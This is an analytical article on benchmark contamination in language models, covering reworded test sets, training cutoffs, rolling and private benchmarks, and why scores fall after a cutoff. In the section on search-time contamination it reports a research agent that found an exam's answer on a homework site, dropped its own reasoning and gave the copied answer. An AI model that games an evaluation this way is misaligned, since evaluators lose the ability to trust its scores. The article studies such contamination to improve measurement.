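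Larger changes to a question make a memory of the original less useful, but also make it harder to keep the difficulty the same. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that new numbers are a good test of memorisation but also change the mathematics of the problem. Even in the pen example, 7 × 8 − 9 is slightly harder to work out than 4 × 6 − 5.

### A new test to match GSM8K

Scale AI took the strongest approach and had people write a new test, GSM1k, without using language models. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers matched its difficulty to GSM8K's. They estimated how many steps each GSM8K problem takes, showed the writers three problems with a given number of steps, and asked for new ones with the same number. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing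 its answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. The writers' answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than GSM8K's, which can make a problem harder for a model, so the researchers removed problems until the answer sizes matched, leaving 1,205 problems.

People could barely tell GSM8K problems from the new GSM1k problems. Asked to pick the one new problem out of five, they were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a separate trial, 14 people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.4 GSM1k problems. GSM1k therefore seems no harder for people, although 14 is a small group.

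The models with the largest drops scored 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new test, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. For a model that scores about 70%, chance could produce a gap of three or four points between tests of this size, but it can't easily explain a gap of 8.

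The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, scored almost as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, and some Claude models scored slightly better. They may still have seen GSM8K, because memorised answers can add little to a score near full marks. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations, that the leading models were good enough not to need recall or that their developers had filtered the training data more carefully. They leaned towards the first, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't fall, and the company seemed unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone.

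Even the models whose scores fell could solve new problems. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

The researchers also tested whether the falls were linked to memory of GSM8K's text. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and this is usually higher for text from its training data. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test problems tended to fall further, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would be a stronger link, but the analysis itself gives it as the correlation.)

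That link is fairly weak, and there were clear exceptions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest falls but assigned a fairly low probability to the test. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its feedback training may have leaked the correct reasoning steps but not the problems. The Llemma models assigned a high probability to the test, and their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, but their scores barely fell. A fall could also have occurred without any exposure to the test, if developers trained a model on similar problems or released whichever version scored best on GSM8K.

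### New names and numbers

Templates are an easier way to make new questions. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Phi-2 fell from 53% to 41.4% and Gemma 2 9B from 87% to 79.1%, but GPT-4o barely changed, going from 95% to 94.9%.

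Scores changed less when only the names in a question were changed than when the numbers were. Memorisation would produce this pattern, because the old answer is still correct with new names but wrong with new numbers. The pattern would also appear if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one possible cause, and also hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

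The statistical evidence for a fall was weak. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each of the 25 models separately and found that only three did significantly worse on the new versions, while one did significantly better. Two of these four results are doubtful because they may come from copying errors. In the original paper, Gemma 7B, one of the three that did worse, has exactly the same GSM-Symbolic score as the version of it trained to follow instructions, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the original questions. Llama 3 8B, the model that improved, also has the same GSM-Symbolic score as its instruction-trained version, despite a different score on the original questions.

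The new versions may also have been harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, the original question is about 62 toys, but the template allows only totals between 100 and 500. A post in ICLR Blogposts estimated that the larger numbers in this one template would reduce Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all the arithmetic right from 86.6% to 82.1%. The model's score on the whole test fell by 5.9 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that arithmetic was not the main problem. Gemma 2 9B got 98.9% of its calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a problem takes four calculations, that difference would lower the model's score by about two points, but its score fell by eight.

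Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models, using a method that accounts for dependence among the 50 versions of each question. They confirmed that the numbers in the new versions tend to be larger. Scores changed significantly for only 8 of the 20 models, and larger numbers could account for about half of those changes. For five of the eight, the change was no longer significant when the researchers put the prompt's worked examples in any of four other formats. Memorised answers may have contributed to some of the falls in scores, but GSM-Symbolic is poor evidence that they were the main cause.

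Mirzadeh and colleagues found that scores fell much further when they added an irrelevant detail to each question, such as five of the kiwis someone picked being "a bit smaller than average". GPT-4o dropped from 94.9% to 63.1%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The original questions were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant details, and scores again fell sharply. GPT-5.5 then checked whether a reasonable reader might think each detail mattered, and judged only 117 of the 945 to be truly irrelevant. On those 117 questions, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, which could easily be chance.

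The filter may have kept mostly easy questions, and a second model used as a checker disagreed with GPT-5.5 about many of them. Still, the result suggests that much of the fall in scores came from ambiguous questions. For example, a solver told that five kiwis are small may reasonably wonder whether to leave them out.

### Small changes that alter the solution

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, used harder problems and made two kinds of change to each. They took 279 problems from the most difficult level of MATH, a set of American contest problems. In the simple version of each problem, the original method still works. In the hard version, an equally small edit means that the solver needs a different and more difficult method. The correct answer changed in both versions, so repeating the old one would earn nothing. These are some of the scores for the 18 models they tested:

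| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

o1-mini and o1-preview did as well after the simple change as before it, so their original scores probably owed little to memorised answers.

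MetaMath, a small mathematics model, is a clear example of the opposite. MATH has one part for training models and another for testing them, and Huang and colleagues took problems from both. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original problems from the training part but only 7.3% after the simple change. On the test part, its score rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Llama 3.1 8B shows a smaller difference of the same kind, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on the training part and rising from 24.3% to 26.1% on the test part. If the new numbers had only made the problems harder, Llama should have done worse on both parts. The test problems act as a control, which GSM-Symbolic lacked.

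Every model did worse on the hard versions, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these problems are more difficult, so the size of the drop doesn't measure the effect of memorisation. They examined 20 errors from each of o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to memorisation. One original problem asked for all the solutions and the new version asked only for the smallest, but o1-mini sometimes still listed them all.

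In this study, memorisation mostly means using a familiar method where it doesn't apply, rather than recalling an answer. For 15 of the 18 models, fewer than 10% of the errors on hard versions repeated the original problem's answer. The exceptions were o1-mini and two Gemini 2.0 models.

### Charts and images

These models are now old, but developers use the same method on newer ones. In April 2026, Anthropic used it to check Claude Mythos Preview's score on CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Anthropic had filtered the test's images out of the training data, but a search showed that most of the questions were still there as text, with their answers.

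Anthropic's staff then rewrote 100 of the questions by hand so that the answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. They might change a question about the second-highest line on a chart to one about the second-lowest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the new versions than on the originals. *Section 6*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's report, gives Mythos Preview's scores as 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the new versions.

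The model had therefore been exposed to much of the test, but there is no sign that this raised its score. A large effect is unlikely, because a model that relied on recalled answers would have got the new versions wrong. There could still be a small effect, because each version had only 100 questions. The uncertainty in the score difference could be as much as 10 points either way, though it is probably less because the questions come in matched pairs. All three models also improved on the new versions, which may mean these were slightly easier, and that could hide a small benefit from memorisation.

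Anthropic could not do the same for MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level questions with images. Many of the images were in the training data, mainly from textbooks and homework sites, but few of the questions could easily be turned into new ones of equal difficulty. The charts could be reworked this way, but Anthropic thought they were too small and unrepresentative a part of the test. It left the MMMU-Pro score out of its report.

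Others continued to publish scores on the test. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 first in September, with 90.64%, although the firm no longer runs the test on new models because scores are so high. Anthropic's decision means that the company had no good way to find out whether memorised answers raised such scores, but it isn't evidence that they did.

### Memorisation or sensitivity to wording

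If a model's score falls when a test is reworded, the model may have memorised the original test. It may also be sensitive to the wording of any question, including questions it has never seen. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) gives both explanations for lower scores on altered tests.

There is good evidence that models are sensitive to wording and layout. *perturber* (2026) cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which small changes to the input lowered accuracy by up to 12%, and a single change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. *Brittlebench* (2026) measured how much the ranking of models stayed the same after various changes, with 1 meaning an identical order. Without worked examples in the prompt, the figure was 0.89 after free paraphrasing but only 0.63 after changes to line breaks. If memory of the exact text were the main cause of this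 sensitivity, paraphrasing should have disturbed the ranking more than changing line breaks did.

A reworded question can also be harder in ways that its writer didn't intend. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), GPT-4o rewrote 100 MMLU questions, once as paraphrases and once with indirect references in place of names. The paper argues that a model's accuracy should fall if it relies on familiar wording, because the knowledge required stays the same. That is reasonable for the paraphrases, but a question about "the emperor who died on Saint Helena" first requires the model to identify Napoleon, so a model that had never seen the test could also do worse.

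The best way to separate these explanations is to measure how much rewording lowers scores when memorisation is impossible. Evaluators can use models trained before the test was published, as Xiao and Cheng did for HellaSwag, or alter unpublished questions, as Akimitsu did with his economics problems. A fall in scores on other tests is evidence of memorisation only if it is larger than the fall measured this way.

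Wrong answers can also help show why a model failed. If a model answers 19 to the version of the pen problem with Omar's 56 pencils, it is probably recalling the original. If it answers 46, it has more likely subtracted incorrectly.

### When the score doesn't change

A steady score is the strongest evidence against memorisation when the correct answers have changed, as in the CharXiv variants. It is much weaker evidence after a light paraphrase, because a model that has memorised 19 as the answer to the problem about Maya's pens can recall it without the exact wording. Its training data may even have included a paraphrase.

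*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tested models on altered questions from MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. It found no association between three signs of contamination and how well the models' scores held up. Scores also held up on altered questions from BioASQ, a biomedical test, but many of those questions can be answered from general biomedical knowledge. The paper concludes that a steady score on altered questions can't by itself prove either understanding or memorisation.

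The same caution applies to GPT-4o's steady scores on the UK medical paper that Newton and colleagues rewrote. The new versions tested the same facts, so a model could have recognised the questions. GPT-4o's high score on their entirely new questions is much better evidence that it didn't need to recognise questions to answer them correctly.

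## How clean is a newly published exam, and for how long?

Researchers usually infer that a model wasn't trained on a newly published exam if the exam came out after the model's training cutoff. But the stated cutoff may not describe the training data accurately, and a model with web access can look up the answers after training. Even if an exam is completely new to one model, it will already be public when a company trains the next, so it may be in that model's training data.

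### Stated and effective cutoffs

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) developed a method for estimating a separate cutoff for each source in a model's training data. A source's "effective cutoff", their term, is the date of the version that best matches the model. Wikipedia suited the method because its pages change constantly. The researchers collected monthly versions of 5,000 of its most heavily edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023.

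They then measured how well a model predicted the opening of each version, using a standard measure called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

Perplexity is low when the model assigns high probabilities to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, as it usually does for text from its training data. For each month, the researchers dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

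Three models trained on a public collection called the Pile best matched Wikipedia as it was in March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to old copies of pages. New crawls of the web pick up many of these copies, and the software that removes duplicates misses those that differ slightly. One of the Falcon models best matched Wikipedia from about January 2020. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but other websites had copied the articles, as they also copy exam papers.

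An exam published after a model's effective cutoff can still be in the training data. RedPajama's data contained the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so it could also have contained an exam from 2021.

Effective cutoffs are more useful for choosing the old exam in a comparison. If the training data contains little from the year before the stated cutoff, it may not include an exam from that year. An evaluator who compared that exam with a post-cutoff one would probably find no drop in score, even if the model had memorised many older exams, because neither exam was in the training data.

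### Quizzing models about dated events

Measuring perplexity requires the probabilities that a model assigns to existing text. Companies rarely provide these for hosted models, which run on the company's own computers. In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, Shankar (2026) instead quizzed models on what happened on a given day, using Wikipedia's lists of daily events and offering eight possible answers to each question. A model's error rate climbs for events near and after the end of its training data, and Shankar used the midpoint of the climb to estimate when the data ends. The climb is gradual because training data contains less about recent events and because models can sometimes guess what happened next.

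Shankar's estimate for GPT-5.4 agreed with OpenAI's stated cutoff. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5's cutoff as May 2026, but the model did no better in the quiz than earlier models with a January cutoff. Shankar got the same result when he asked about versions of software packages. He stresses that all his figures are estimates.

One possible explanation is that Opus 5's pretraining data ended around the start of the year and only its post-training data ran to May. Post-training often uses problems with answers that a computer can check, and contest problems are ideal for that. The model could therefore have been trained on a mathematics contest from March 2026 even if it can't answer questions about that month's news. An evaluator who relied on the quiz would treat that contest as unseen. If the stated and estimated cutoffs differ, the later one is safer to use.

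### New releases of an old model

Companies often build several models on one pretraining run. Shankar estimates that all of Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards share a run that ended in late December 2025. If he is right, their pretraining data covers roughly the same events. But the newer models may have had further training on newer material, so an exam that is clean for one model may not be clean for the next.

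A hosted model can also change while keeping its name. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which tests models on visual puzzles, lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in September 2026 and another version, labelled 1017, in October. The score on ARC-AGI-2, the second edition of the puzzles, rose from 72.9% to 78.1%. If a company updated a model without labelling the new version, an evaluator who gave it the old exam before the update and the new exam after it would unknowingly be comparing two different models. Giving both exams on the same day and recording the exact version largely avoids this.

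A newly published exam may contain older questions, as the MathArena team found when it searched the web for the AIME 2025 problems. A test drawn from new research papers can also contain older text, since researchers often reuse passages from their earlier work.

### Answers found during the test

A training cutoff doesn't prevent contamination if the model can search the web during the exam and find answers that candidates have posted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied this with older medical tests in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026). They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent that searches the web, opens pages and reasons about what it finds. In one case, the agent found the question and answer on the homework-help site Chegg, dropped its own reasoning and gave Chegg's answer.

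The researchers looked for three kinds of exposure. The mildest was a search result pointing to a site likely to hold the test, such as a dataset library or a collection of exam questions. The second was a page with the question's wording, and the third was a page containing both the question and its answer. They used another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to decide whether a page gave the answer. When people checked its decisions on one test, it had found 83% of the true cases and raised no false alarms.

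The table shows the agent's scores with and without search, and the number of questions for which it found a page with the answer.

| Test | Search off | Search on | Answers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 34 of 1,273 (3%) |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 507 of 2,089 (24%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 42 of 544 (8%) |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 23 of 2,450 (1%) |
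| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 3 of 149 (2%) |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 9 of 298 (3%) |

Most of the improvement from searching did not come from finding the answers. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points although the agent found answers to only 1% of the questions, so it must mainly have found useful medical information. On MedMCQA, the agent scored about 85% on the questions whose answers it didn't find and 87% on the whole test. If those questions were as hard as the rest, finding answers added two or three points.

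Wang and colleagues conclude that exposure during a search can inflate scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions from many fields. They appear to have got this figure by comparing the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) with its score on the 77 for which no suspicious site appeared in the search results (20.8%). But the agent found only three answers, which could add at most two points. The other 72 questions may have been easier. On MedQA, by contrast, the agent scored lower when a suspicious site appeared (88.0%) than when none did (92.8%), perhaps because it searched more when a question was hard.

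The researchers also say that once the agent had found an answer, it got over 95% of questions right, however difficult the test. But on MedXpertQA, it found answers to 22 questions in the main group and got only 16 of those questions (73%) right, so finding an answer didn't guarantee that the agent would use it.

The size of the problem depends heavily on the search tool. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, while Tongyi DeepResearch did so for only about 3% of the questions in the whole test. Switching search off avoids the problem. If searching is part of what the exam tests, evaluators can block pages that contain the exam and log every page the model opens.

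### Picking the version that scores best

Releasing whichever version of a model scores best can inflate the score even on a new exam, and may have raised some AIME 2024 scores. Suppose ten equally able versions each have an 80% chance of solving each problem in a new 30-question contest. The standard error of each score is about 7 points, and the best of ten independent results is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the mean. The best-scoring version will therefore score about 91% on average, despite having the same 80% chance of solving each problem as the others.

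With 430 questions instead of 30, the advantage shrinks to about three points. It would also be smaller in practice, because versions of the same model tend to miss the same questions. But checking dates would reveal nothing wrong, since every version finished training before the contest.

Testing a model that came out before the exam rules this out. For example, o3-mini came out before AIME 2025. A test maker can also limit how often developers see their scores. ARC Prize tells companies that its evaluations are not a development tool and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. It also publishes a single run for each result, which stops anyone from picking the best of several attempts.

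### How soon a new exam becomes an old one

The USA Mathematical Olympiad of March 2026 took place after the training cutoff of Claude Mythos Preview, which was tested on it that spring. Claude Opus 5 has a stated cutoff of May 2026, after the olympiad, and ARC Prize listed results for it on July 24. Within about four months, the olympiad was no longer a post-cutoff exam for Anthropic's newest model.

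An exam stays clean for models that finished training before it was published. An evaluator with a downloaded copy of an open-weight model can still give it the 2026 olympiad years later, as long as nobody has trained that copy further. The old exam can also serve as the pre-cutoff half of the next comparison, alongside a newer exam. But to keep measuring new models, a test maker needs either fresh questions or a way to keep the existing ones out of training data.

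### Tests with regular new editions

A rolling test adds or replaces questions on a schedule. LiveCodeBench does this with dated programming problems. LiveBench, which appeared in 2024, covers a wider range of tasks and takes many questions from recent contests, research papers and news articles. The questions are public after use, so outsiders can check them and repeat the evaluation.

New questions make it harder to compare scores over time. If one model scores 70% on the June edition and another scores 75% in December, the second may be better or its questions may have been easier. The evaluator can find out by giving the December edition to the first model too. That becomes difficult when a company withdraws a hosted model, so it is useful to run a few open-weight models, which remain available, on every edition. This works if they are close enough in ability to the models under test.

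ArxivRoll takes the idea further by using each edition only once. Liang, Yu and colleagues, in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, describe how a program makes a new test every six months from recent papers on the preprint server arXiv. It creates three kinds of question:

- put the shuffled sentences of a passage back in order
- choose the sentences that fill the gaps in a passage
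- choose the text that comes next

The researchers keep the test secret until they have evaluated the models, then publish it and mark it as expired. The design follows the one-time pad, an encryption method that uses each secret key only once.

To check that the questions were stable, they generated the test 32 times from the same articles and gave each version to Llama 3 8B. The scores for each kind of question had a standard deviation below one point. This is limited evidence of stability, because the model scored only between about 24% and 32%. Guessing would give 25% on a question with four options, and would also produce similar scores each time. Reusing the same articles also can't show whether an edition made from next year's papers will be equally difficult.

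Liang and colleagues also compared their ranking of models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlations were 0.76 for ordering sentences, 0.61 for filling gaps and 0.73 for choosing the next text. The questions therefore measure something related to general ability, though people's votes reflect style as well as knowledge.

ArxivRoll measures how much a model's reputation depends on old public tests with a "rugged score". For one pair of tests in the same field, the calculation is:

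2 × (public score − new score) / (public score + new score)

A model that scores 80% on a public mathematics test and 40% on the new one gets 2 × 0.4 / 1.2 = 0.67. But solving school problems and reordering sentences from a mathematics paper are different tasks, so a model that had never seen the public test could get the same result.

Using ranks instead of percentages reduces this problem. If a model ranks second of 20 on the public test and tenth on the new one, a harder test can't fully explain the drop, because the other models took the same tests. But the model may just be worse at reordering sentences. Liang and colleagues explain that the version based on ranks can be compared between editions, but only for the same set of models. The version based on percentages allows new models to join but can't be compared between editions, so neither version works when both the models and the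 tests change.

### Private tests and who can see them

If the questions are kept secret, the exam doesn't need new editions, so scores from different years are easier to compare. But outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the questions.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, shows what can go wrong with a newly published exam. According to Fortune (2025), models such as GPT-4 and Gemini scored below 2% on it, and OpenAI's o3 then scored just over 25% in a demonstration. It emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and that a contract had kept Epoch from revealing this earlier. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding.

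Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50 of them. Epoch was still finalising those 50. OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions, so that Epoch could test models on problems whose solutions no developer had.

These accounts contain no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on FrontierMath. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu described a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. He also called the reserved set "unseen-by-OpenAI", which is too strong if OpenAI receives the problems. A company with the problems could write its own solutions and train on those.

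If a model did much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI could see than on the 50 reserved problems, that would be a reason to suspect contamination. But for a model that scores about 25% on both groups, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±13 points, so the comparison can reveal heavy memorisation but could easily miss a benefit of five or ten points.

### When the company keeps the questions

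To test a hosted model, an evaluator has to send the questions to the company that runs it. ARC Prize therefore divides its secret puzzles into two sets. It sends the "semi-private" set to companies and acknowledges that some of it may leak over time. The fully private set is for its competition and goes to very few people. ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), describes this set as "theoretically free from leakage".

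ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain any data from its tests, and it releases a new edition of the puzzles about once a year. It also keeps web search off, because a model's search queries could spread the secret puzzles to other sites.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap between scores on the public and semi-private puzzles. Developers can train on the public ones, so a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private ones have leaked. But the gap also narrows when models can solve nearly all the puzzles. Several leading models now score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves almost no room for a gap. The two sets also differ in difficulty. It expects higher scores on the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and on the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-3, so the gap means something different in each edition.

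A new Anthropic rule complicated the agreements in June 2026. From June 9, the company would keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days to support its safety work, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a newsletter article, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 under those terms. ARC Prize said it would post the results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

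In lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a commenter quotes Anthropic as promising not to train new Claude models on the retained data, so the risk to the puzzles was probably small. But ARC Prize couldn't have checked what happened to the puzzles, and a single leak could have spoiled the set for every later model.

The policy has since changed, though it isn't entirely clear how. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported in September that Anthropic had reversed it after complaints from business customers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists 30-day retention for these models and for Fable 5.2, unless the company expressly authorises otherwise. Both accounts can be right if Anthropic now grants exceptions. ARC Prize has published scores for Fable 5, including 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, so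 it presumably received one.

Keeping an exam private also can't stop developers from training models on similar questions. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and the model scored 30.2% on the test, compared with 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model on puzzles of the same type, though not necessarily on the actual test puzzles. On Witness, another private test of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 did no better than Fable 5 or Kimi K3, allowing for chance. This would be expected if some of Opus 5's improvement was specific to ARC-AGI-3's format, but the two tests may also measure different skills.

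### Official exams with restricted access

Some exam boards, such as the one that sets the German medical exams, don't publish past questions openly. The main advantage of such exams over a private test made for AI is that thousands of students have answered the same questions, so evaluators can use human results to judge difficulty.

Restricted exams are seldom as secret as a good private test. Each sitting adds candidates who may describe the questions afterwards, and a company could license a question collection for training. Researchers who test a hosted model on the exam must also send the questions to the company that hosts it, as ARC Prize does. They can avoid this with open-weight models by running them on their own computers.

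Other researchers can repeat the test only if the board gives them access too, so a restricted exam works best alongside a public one. If a model scores about as well on both, after allowing for difficulty, the public result becomes more credible. A rolling test is better when outsiders need to check every question, and a private test is better for giving the same questions to successive models.

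### Do private tests stay useful for longer?

If contamination were the main reason that models reach the top of public tests, private tests should hold out longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based tests, 56 public and 4 private, for signs of saturation. They call a test saturated when it can no longer separate the leading models and their scores are close to the highest level that any model has reached. They measured this with an index based on the best and fifth-best scores:

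R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the five best models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are far apart. When calculating the standard error, the researchers treated a test with n questions as though it had only √n, to stop a few huge tests from dominating the results. For example, if the best model scores 95% and the fifth 93% on 400 questions, treating the test as having 20 questions gives an index of 0.93, which they class as very high saturation. Using all 400 questions gives 0.24, which they class as low.

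Recalculating saturation with the full number of questions kept the tests in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the study's five classes. The finding that 29 of the 60 tests had high or very high saturation therefore depends on the method, while the ranking of the tests is more reliable.

Saturation was more common among older tests, rising from 43% of those released in the past two years to 55% of those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when the researchers analysed all the factors together, age and the number of questions were the most consistently linked to saturation. Public and private tests had similar levels of saturation, and the researchers advise test makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

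The comparison is very weak because it includes only four private tests. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. The study also compared tests at only one point in time, so it can't show whether private tests become saturated as fast as public ones.

The index also doesn't measure contamination. The top five models can have similar scores because they have all mastered the subject, they have all memorised the answers, or none of them can solve the remaining questions. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually tune their models to tests that stay the same, but say their analysis doesn't identify the cause. Their result fits the view that scores can reach a ceiling without leaked answers, but it doesn't estimate how much leaked answers raise scores on public tests.

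The ARC Prize competition provides more direct evidence that scores can rise steeply on secret questions. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. The winning programs can run offline, so they don't need to send the puzzles to an outside company or search online for answers. But their developers could practise on public puzzles of the same kind, so the rise is clearer evidence of skill at ARC puzzles than of a general gain in reasoning.

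Changes to the test conditions can also raise a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for that model with the standard set-up, which lets it carry its own notes from step to step. The results table lists 99.95% for GPT-6, apparently with OpenAI's own system for managing what the model remembers during the test. A chart that used the first figure for one month and the second for the next would show a 37-point rise, even with no leaked answers and no change in the model.

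## Does a lower score after the cutoff prove memorisation, and does an equal score rule it out?

A lower score on questions from after a model's training cutoff doesn't prove that it had memorised answers to older ones, and an equal score doesn't rule it out. Evaluators often draw one of these conclusions, but old and new questions differ in more than their dates. Singh points out that questions a model has seen may differ from unseen ones in difficulty, format and popularity.

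### Other reasons for a drop

A model may score lower on new questions because they are harder. A model tested in *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) averaged 57.3% on the AIME problems from 2023, 67.9% on those from 2024 and 52.5% on those from 2025. Its 2025 score was about 15 points below its 2024 score but less than 5 points below its 2023 score. Memorised answers may have raised the 2024 score, but comparing two years' scores alone can't show that.

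Some questions depend on facts that didn't exist when training ended. If a medical exam tests a guideline issued after the cutoff, a model will probably get the question wrong, even if it memorised nothing from earlier exams. Forecasting questions are an extreme case. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate about events settled before their cutoffs than about later ones. Their training data could have included news of the earlier events without including the test questions.

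Knowledge also goes out of date gradually. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on forecasting questions whose outcomes came at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. No outcome could have been in the training data, yet four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier questions than on later ones. A model's knowledge is less out of date a month after its cutoff than a year after it. This can affect questions about law, medicine or software, but not mathematics problems.

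A new edition may also introduce topics or formats that a model handles badly. For instance, if a medical exam began to use labelled pictures after the cutoff, GPT-4o's trouble reading the labels would lower its score even if it had not memorised any earlier answers.

Even when exposure to the answers causes a drop, the drop can be larger than the amount exposure raised the old score. Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same news-style documents, but removed the outcomes of past events from one copy's documents. Most of the outcomes (83%) were "no", and the copy that saw them began to lean towards "no" on later questions, which made it less accurate there. Its drop at the cutoff was 0.052 on their scoring scale, about twice the average benefit of seeing the outcomes on the old questions (0.024).

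### Answers that a model never finished

A score can also drop because answers are cut off before the model finishes. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested a small DeepSeek reasoning model with a training cutoff of July 2024. They stopped each answer at 10,000 tokens and recorded whether the model had finished its reasoning by then. The model scored 58.5% on 200 AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and 36.7% on the 30 problems from AIME 2025.

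| | AIME 1983–2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished answers | 124 of 200 (62.0%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |
| Correct when finished | 112 of 124 (90.3%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Correct when unfinished | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |
| Correct overall | 117 of 200 (58.5%) | 11 of 30 (36.7%) |

The model correctly answered every 2025 problem it finished. Nearly all of the 22-point gap comes from the difference in how often it finished. If it had finished only 36.7% of the older problems, with its accuracy on finished answers and its accuracy on unfinished answers both unchanged, it would have scored about 37% on those too.

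Oladri and colleagues suggest that the 2025 problems were harder or less like the training data, and that memorised answers weren't the main cause of the gap. However, the model got five (6.6%) of the unfinished older problems right, which they attribute to partial memorisation of the answers. These five account for 2.5 percentage points of the older score.

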